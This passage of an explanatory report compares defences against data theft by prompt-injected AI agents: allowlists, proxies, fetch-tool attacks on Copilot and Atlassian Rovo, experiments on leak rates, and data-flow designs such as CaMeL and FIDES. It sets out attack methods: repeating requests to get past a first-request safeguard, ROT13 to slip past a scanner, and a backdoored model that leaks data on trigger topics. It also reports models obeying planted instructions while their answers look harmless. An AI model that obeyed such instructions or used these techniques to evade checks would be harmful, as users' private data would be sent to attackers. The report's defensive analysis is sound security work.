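Claude Code has a similar feature called masking, which keeps the user's key secret but doesn't control whose account receives a file. Claude Code's proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key wherever the placeholder appears in a request. A request with an attacker's key contains no placeholder, so the proxy sends it unchanged.

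Masking also needs a list of the hosts that may receive each real key. According to Anthropic, if the user doesn't name these hosts, the proxy will insert the key into requests to every allowed domain. If one of these is a shared domain where a stranger can read incoming requests, planted text could get the agent to send the placeholder there, and the proxy would replace it with the real key. Naming one host for each key prevents this.

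Three rules would treat requests from the firm's agent as follows if its allowlist permits both a file-storage API and a shared domain for web pages.

| Request | Host check alone | GET, HEAD and OPTIONS only | User's own token required for the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to the API with the stranger's key | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Upload to the API with the firm's token | Passes | Blocked, even if the user wants it | Passes, and the file stays in the firm's account |
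| Request for the stranger's page on the shared domain, with a discount in the address | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Requiring the user's own token is the most precise of these rules, since it stops the theft without blocking legitimate uploads. But it needs a separate rule for each service, because services accept credentials in different places. It also assumes that data in the user's account stays private. On a code-hosting site, the agent could use the user's token to post a password in a public comment, where the attacker could read it. For such a service, the proxy has to restrict what the agent may do as well as which account it uses.

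### Fetch tools that can open any page

Many assistants can't run programs but have a tool that opens a web page and returns its text. The vendor's servers usually send the request, so neither the user's browser nor a sandbox proxy can check it. Such a tool is most useful when it can open pages anywhere on the web, so limiting it to a short list of domains would defeat much of its purpose.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on the fetch tool of Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. As in SearchLeak, the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot ran the prompt in the link. The prompt was an instruction to open an address containing the victim's private data.

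Microsoft had a safeguard that removed sensitive data from such addresses. Varonis found that it applied only to the first request, so its researchers had Copilot do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent the phrase on the second.

The attacker could also use the server's replies to request more items, such as the user's location or a summary of the last conversation, and Copilot sent each one in the address of its next request. This continued even after the victim closed the chat. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first question. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

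Varonis reported a related attack in December 2025. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that Copilot's responses said a link could not run a prompt by itself, but also revealed an undocumented setting that allowed this. When the victim clicked the link, the prompt made Copilot search the connected apps, which could include Gmail and Google Drive, put the results in a web address, and open it. In a test, the researchers extracted an email that contained a password. A separate flaw let a web page add lasting instructions to Copilot's memory when a user asked for a summary of the page.

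Microsoft patched CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. It rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis found no sign that criminals had used the attack. The request would have been hard to spot because it looked like the ordinary page requests Copilot makes all day.

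Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira and the document service Confluence, had this problem in its assistant Rovo. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and documents to the attacker's web address and opens it. If the user returns to the chat later, they see the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the request.

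The attack worked even with web search turned off for the whole organisation, because that setting removed Rovo's ability to search but left the tool that opens the results. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May 2026 and published it more than two months later, when Atlassian had stopped replying and Rovo was still vulnerable.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) objects that the victim still has to expose Rovo to the poisoned file and make a request. Both are ordinary uses of an assistant, so the label seems fair, but the attacker must first get the file to the victim. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), a separate attack, did require the victim to click a crafted link. It then used Rovo's browsing agent to send company data to the public web, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. Atlassian has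 fixed that flaw.

These products needed to check where an address came from before opening it. PromptArmor's main criticism is that nothing stopped Rovo from opening an address it had built itself. Reprompt and CoSnitch also depended on Copilot adding private data to an address. OpenAI's rule that an address must already be in its public index would have stopped such requests, but not an attack that makes the agent choose among pages prepared in advance.

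A fetch tool has to apply whatever rule it uses to every request, including retries and redirects. W3C gives browser makers a procedure for checking redirects, but developers of a fetch tool have to write the equivalent themselves. Many programming libraries follow redirects by default.

### Which lessons from displayed images carry over?

Permitted hosts create the same weaknesses in an agent's allowlist as in an image allowlist. Weaknesses caused by how browsers enforce CSP mostly don't affect agents, because an operator can build a proxy with different rules.

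| Lesson from displayed images | Does it apply to an agent's own requests? |
|---|---|
| Strangers may be able to receive data on a shared domain | Yes, and they may receive whole files through an account |
| A permitted service may fetch another address | Yes, and a program can also use relays that require POST or special headers |
| A permitted domain may change hands | Yes, because a match on the name doesn't show who owns it |
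| The choice among fixed addresses can carry data | Yes, and a program can make far more requests than an answer can show images |
| The policy ignores the query | Only if the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic |
| Paths stop counting after a redirect | No, if the proxy can read paths |
| Name lookups may escape the policy | No, if the sandbox has no way to make them |
| The browser applies the rule to every image on the page | No, because each tool may use a different route to the network |

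The number of requests matters more for programs than for images. With 64 prepared addresses, each request conveys 6 bits, so sending 1,500 bytes takes 2,000 requests. A user would notice an answer with 2,000 images, but a program can make that many requests in minutes without displaying anything. simedw's firewall limits how fast the agent can open connections and how many it can have open at once. These limits slow a leak, but only a cap on total requests, or on the data they can carry, limits its size.

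Companies often stopped image leaks by turning images off, which left their assistants usable. Turning off an agent's network access is more limiting. A coding agent can often work offline if its setup scripts have already downloaded the packages it needs, as in Codex cloud. An agent that compares suppliers' current prices can't download everything in advance, because it may have to read one page to find out which page it needs next.

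## How do allowlists compare with other defences?

Instead of confining an agent to a list of sites, a developer can tell the model to ignore instructions in web pages, choose a model trained to resist such instructions, or scan outgoing requests for passwords. These defences let the agent visit new sites, so an allowlist is worth the inconvenience only if it prevents thefts that they miss.

### The Silent Egress experiment

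In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested several defences against the same attack. They built an agent that ran entirely on their own equipment. When a user asked it to summarise a web page, the agent fetched the page and gave its title, description and text to the model, along with an API key. The page contained an instruction to check the connection first by requesting an address with the key in it, and a second server recorded whatever arrived. The model was qwen2.5:7b, which is freely available and, at about seven billion parameters, small by current standards.

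The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the model had to send the key whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

Data reached the collecting server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%, though the abstract gives 89%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check of the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

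Splitting the key made the attack stealthier but less reliable. The agent sent something in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the key whole, and in 185 of 240 when it had to send pieces. The share of runs with recognisable secret data in the first request fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. A four-character piece looks like an ordinary tracking code, so a scanner that examines one request at a time may let it through. But the attacker needs all four pieces, and the paper doesn't give the share of runs in which they all arrived. Its figure of 15.8% for the first three requests together also looks wrong, because by the paper's own definition it can't be lower than the figure for the first request alone.

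Splitting doesn't help against an allowlist, because every piece goes to the same forbidden host.

### What each defence achieved

The researchers then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with the instruction in the page's body and the key sent whole. They ran each set-up 30 times.

| Defence | What it did | Model tried to send the key | Key got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 100% |
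| Warning | Told the model that web content is data, not commands | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags | Marked web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | Both of these | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | Blocked every host except four | 100% | 0% |
| "Redirect detection" | Blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and suspicious words in the path | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | Blocked addresses containing words such as "secret" or "api_key" | 23.3% | 0% |
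| Entropy filter | Blocked long values that looked random | 0% | 0% |

The warning prevented a third of the leaks. Adding tags to it reduced the leaks from 20 to 17 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance. The allowlist blocked every request, although the model still tried to send the key each time.

That zero was certain in advance because the list held `example.com` and three hosts of an invented company, and the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was not among them. The result confirms that the check works when the model has failed, but the experiment didn't include shared domains or relays. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can get past a list through compromised sites, abandoned subdomains and open redirects.

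The other zeros are weaker evidence. The abstract recommends "redirect-chain analysis", but the check in the experiment didn't follow redirects. It looked for warning signs in a single address, and "collect" was one of its forbidden words. The paper's sample attacks send their data to a path called `/collect`, so an attacker might have got through by renaming the path.

The entropy filter never had anything to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values under monitoring. But the filter examines a request only after the model has written it, and they don't explain how the model would know it was being monitored. Entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a value are, and the filter blocked values above 4.0 bits per character. The paper's sample key, `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, has about 3.85 bits per character, so it would have passed. Any four-character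 piece of it would also have passed, because the filter ignored values of ten characters or fewer.

An experiment on one small model can't predict how often current products leak. The researchers put the key in plain view and gave the model almost no standing instructions, to favour the attacker. The same model behaved quite differently for Rahman and Kim, who told it to keep the secret. It leaked in 10% of their runs with openly worded attacks and 62.5% with reworded ones. Lan and colleagues didn't test stronger models, but they argue that these could be worse, because a model that follows instructions more reliably may also follow planted ones. The allowlist result carries over to other models better than the leak rate does, because the check works the same way whichever model wrote the request.

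### Tests with other models

Rahman and Kim also compared defences, using an agent that ran on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. The agent read pages containing the reworded instructions that had worked on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for web content | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a published method of training a model to ignore instructions in data | 32.5% |
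| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| One model plans and another reads the page | 0% |

In the study, repeated runs of one set-up differed by about 13 percentage points, so the order of the first three rows means little. SecAlign did stop a cruder attack in all 20 trials, and the same attack succeeded every time against the untrained model. The researchers had therefore installed SecAlign correctly, but its training didn't cover the kind of attack it failed to stop. As in *Silent Egress*, the allowlist scored zero by construction.

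Several simpler defences worked in some tests but failed when a detail changed. GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 runs when its policy listed forbidden ways to send the secret and added "in any form". Without that phrase, it leaked the secret in 48.8% of runs. A scanner that searched outgoing requests for the secret, and could undo several common encodings, caught every encoding it was designed to handle but always missed ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

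A second model did better when its only job was to judge pages. It flagged all 80 poisoned pages and no clean ones, but the researchers had told it what to look for. Attackers can also keep trying new wordings. Against GPT-4o, rewording one known trick succeeded about 96% of the time within three attempts.

The ChatGPT product resisted all 48 valid attempts with pages of this kind. Rahman and Kim couldn't tell whether a newer model, a filter or something else was responsible, and they tested only whether the secret appeared in the reply.

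More recent models still follow planted instructions, but at very different rates. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports tests on tasks involving legal filings and privileged email. Indirect attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, 58.1% against GPT-5.4, 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6. All four models now have successors. A rate of 9.5% is a great improvement, but an attacker who can send twenty emails may need only one to work.

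In one of the most effective attacks, planted text changed the recipient of an email. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) also measured theft by email. Four Gemini models sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs without the malicious document. When they could retrieve it, each model leaked data in 1 to 10 of its 10 runs. A list of permitted web hosts wouldn't stop this kind of theft, so the developer would need a list of permitted recipients.

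### A table of judgements about EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against EchoLeak, the zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their table records their judgement rather than measurements. They describe it as theoretical in the caption and state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, although one sentence in the paper refers to "our tests". The version below leaves out two of the six columns. A dash means they considered the defence irrelevant to that step.

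| Defence | Outside text steers the model | Image loads by itself | Permitted service relays the data | Zero-click theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text in the prompt | Stops | – | – | Fails |
| Answering only from internal sources by default | Stops | – | – | Fails |
| Restricting the format of answers | Stops | Fails | – | Fails |
| Allowing or denying particular addresses | – | Fails | Stops | Stops |
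| Strict CSP | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Proxy that fetches only signed image addresses | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Human approval | Stops | Stops | – | Stops |
| Monitoring outgoing data | – | – | – | Fails |

The last column roughly matches the experiments, in which defences that control destinations do better than those that try to steer the model. The first column overrates marking outside text, since tags alone achieved nothing in *Silent Egress*.

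Whether a strict CSP stops relays also depends on what "strict" means. Reddy and Gujral advise permitting only those of the application's own hosts that it needs, without wildcards. EchoLeak's relay was on one of Microsoft's own hosts, so that advice might not have excluded it. Signed image addresses did not stop CamoLeak, which got data out through a proxy that used them.

### Does an allowlist defeat the purpose of web search?

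In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) argue that listing domains is impractical for a general search tool. People use such a tool to find answers on sites they have never heard of. A short list would remove most of its value, and a list long enough to be useful would include many places where an attacker can receive data. Zhang and Pei add that agents usually ask permission for a whole tool. A user who approves "web search" never sees the individual addresses, so the theft can go unnoticed among ordinary searches.

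In the researchers' own attack, an attacker trains a freely available model to behave normally until certain subjects come up, then publishes it for download. When a user mentions one of those subjects, the model reads what the agent has stored about the user and puts it in a request to the attacker's server, which poses as a documentation search. The hidden behaviour appeared in more than 94% of the trials for every model and subject tested. The researchers also tested the server's replies on two products that filter retrieved text. Replies that simply answered the question passed more than 98% of the time because they contained nothing suspicious.

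In this attack the model itself is hostile, so it is not prompt injection. Training the model to resist planted text would not help the user, and neither would giving it instructions. A check outside the model would still help, as Zhang and Pei also conclude. Elsewhere they recommend restricting search tools to vetted hosts, with limits on how much each tool may send and how random its requests may look. They don't reconcile this recommendation with their view that listing domains is impractical.

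The two positions are compatible if the allowlist depends on the assistant's task. An assistant that answers questions about a company's own products needs only a few hosts, but an agent that researches any subject needs many more. Rahman and Kim make the same distinction between closed and open sets of destinations, and say their experiment can't show how common closed sets are. That is the main gap in the evidence for allowlists. The tests measure stolen secrets, but not how many useful requests a list would have blocked.

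### Lists per task, cached pages and approval

Developers have three ways to keep some control over destinations without one permanent list for everything.

**A list for each task** can be short. If the small firm's purchasing manager asks for current prices from four named suppliers, the agent needs only those four sites. The host application can draw up the list from the manager's request before the agent reads any outside text, so a poisoned page can't add to it. This works when the request determines the sites. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed series of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Checking four named suppliers comes close to that, but to find out who owns each supplier and whether the owner is solvent, the agent has to read one page to learn which site comes next.

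**Caching pages in advance** removes the need to judge which sites are safe, because the attacker's server receives no request. But the purchasing manager may see yesterday's price when it has since changed, and the cache may lack a supplier's trade prices if they are behind a login.

**Approval for new sites** keeps the whole web available and leaves the decision to the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a version called Safe Url. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A manager who doesn't know whether `stats.example` is trustworthy will recognise the firm's discounts in the information shown. This helps less if the model has encoded the discounts. People also get used to approving prompts, as Anthropic found with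 Claude Code, and Lan and colleagues add that most people can't tell whether a request described as a connectivity check is genuine.

A check like Safe Url also protects only the features that use it. Rehberger notes on Embrace The Red that some OpenAI developers may not know about Safe Url, and that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked the company's earlier image check. A firewall around the whole agent doesn't depend on each feature's developer adding a check.

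### What stricter designs block and cost

Some designs give up more than an allowlist does in exchange for closing the gaps in it.

| Design | What it blocks | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Domain allowlist | Requests to unlisted hosts | Every site that nobody has listed |
| No external images | Every leak through an image that loads by itself | Pictures from other servers |
| Lockdown Mode | Live requests from several ChatGPT features | Current web pages, Deep Research, agent mode and some app actions |
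| Data-flow rules | Tool calls that the data read so far makes unsafe | Some tasks in which outside text decides the next step |

Turning off external images is the simplest defence. With no outside host permitted, an attacker has no shared domain to rent space on, no relay to find and no set of prepared addresses to choose from. GitHub did this in Copilot Chat after CamoLeak, OpenAI did it in the Codex app for macOS, and Google does it in Gemini.

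A rule that blocks images from external servers takes little away from an assistant that discusses contracts or code, since the host application can still show pictures the user has uploaded and charts it draws itself. A shopping assistant would be much less useful without product photographs, so its developers would have to copy them to their own server in advance. The rule does not stop data theft through links, link previews or the assistant's tools.

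### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode extends the idea from images to most of ChatGPT's live connections. OpenAI introduced it for organisations on 13 February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June. It is meant to stop the last step of a theft, so planted text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make the answer wrong.

OpenAI limits some features and disables others where it can't give a firm guarantee. Besides the limits on browsing and images, users can't let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and programming, connect to the network. ChatGPT can analyse files that users upload, but it can't download files to analyse. Image generation, memory and conversation sharing are unchanged.

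Connected apps are harder to deal with, because a company may need its assistant to read its files and update its records. On personal accounts, OpenAI blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps where these conflict with the mode's protections. In organisations, administrators decide which apps and actions to permit, and OpenAI advises them on the risk:

- It recommends against any action in an untrusted app, even reading.
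- It also recommends against actions that change something in a trusted app if an outsider might see the change.
- It rates reading from a trusted app as a lower risk, because it leaves nothing for an outsider to see, although it can supply the private data for a theft.

This advice applies to app actions the way an allowlist applies to hosts. Following it means checking who can see the result of an action, which the developers of Claude's first sandbox failed to do when they permitted uploads to their own API.

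Willison (2026) approves of the design because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on another AI model that an attacker could also mislead. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says that for people at higher risk, it is worth losing some functions for the added protection. Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which then has only the ordinary protections.

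The guarantee depends on how well the code enforces it. Researchers bypassed the mode with popups from an HTML preview, a flaw that OpenAI had fixed by the time TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported it.

### Rules that follow the data

An allowlist permits the same destinations whatever the agent has read. Data-flow rules adjust restrictions to what it has read, so an agent can browse freely until it opens a confidential document, such as a contract.

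CaMeL, a design published in 2025, uses two models. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before every tool call. A poisoned price list can make the reading model report a false price, but it can't add a step to the plan.

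FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model decide its steps as it goes and attaches two labels to everything it reads. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label says whether the data comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two sources, the result gets the stricter label of each kind. Suppose the manager and the accountant may read the contracts, and all staff may read the firm's handbook. Only people on both lists may receive an answer based on both documents:

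{manager, accountant} ∩ {all staff} = {manager, accountant}

If the agent now follows planted text and tries to send that answer to the stranger, ordinary code checks the recipient against the label and blocks the message. The integrity label provides a second barrier. Once the agent has read the stranger's price list, everything that follows counts as untrusted, and the rules can block the agent from sending any email outside the firm.

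Applied strictly, this rule would make the agent useless after it read its first outside document. To avoid this, FIDES keeps the document in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then, for example, file a price list in a folder without reading it. If it needs a fact from the list, a second model without tools extracts the fact in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Such an answer cannot contain instructions, so the developer can allow the agent to act on it.

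Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. FIDES stopped every attack when suitable rules were on. Without the rules, every design they tested, including FIDES, failed to stop some attacks, so keeping documents in variables was not enough by itself.

When both agents were under the rules, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the rules off, it completed 6.3% fewer because of its extra machinery. These figures don't show the protection's full effect on task completion, which would require comparing FIDES under the rules with an ordinary agent that has none.

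The evidence is mixed on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Rahman and Kim say its designers report substantially larger losses on tasks that depend on what the agent reads. Rahman and Kim's own simplified version succeeded on 9 of 10 harmless pages, but they call this the friendly case because the plan didn't depend on the page.

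With data-flow rules, the order of work matters. The firm's agent can look up the suppliers' current prices and then open the contracts. If it opens the contracts first, the rules should stop it from visiting the suppliers' sites, because the addresses it requests could reveal the discounts. An allowlist that includes the four suppliers' sites would permit either order.

Labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are public, so the rules don't protect a password that the user types into the chat. An agent can also follow every rule about tool calls and still put the discounts in an image address in its final answer. To prevent this, the host application has to apply the same rules to whatever it displays, or refuse to load the image.
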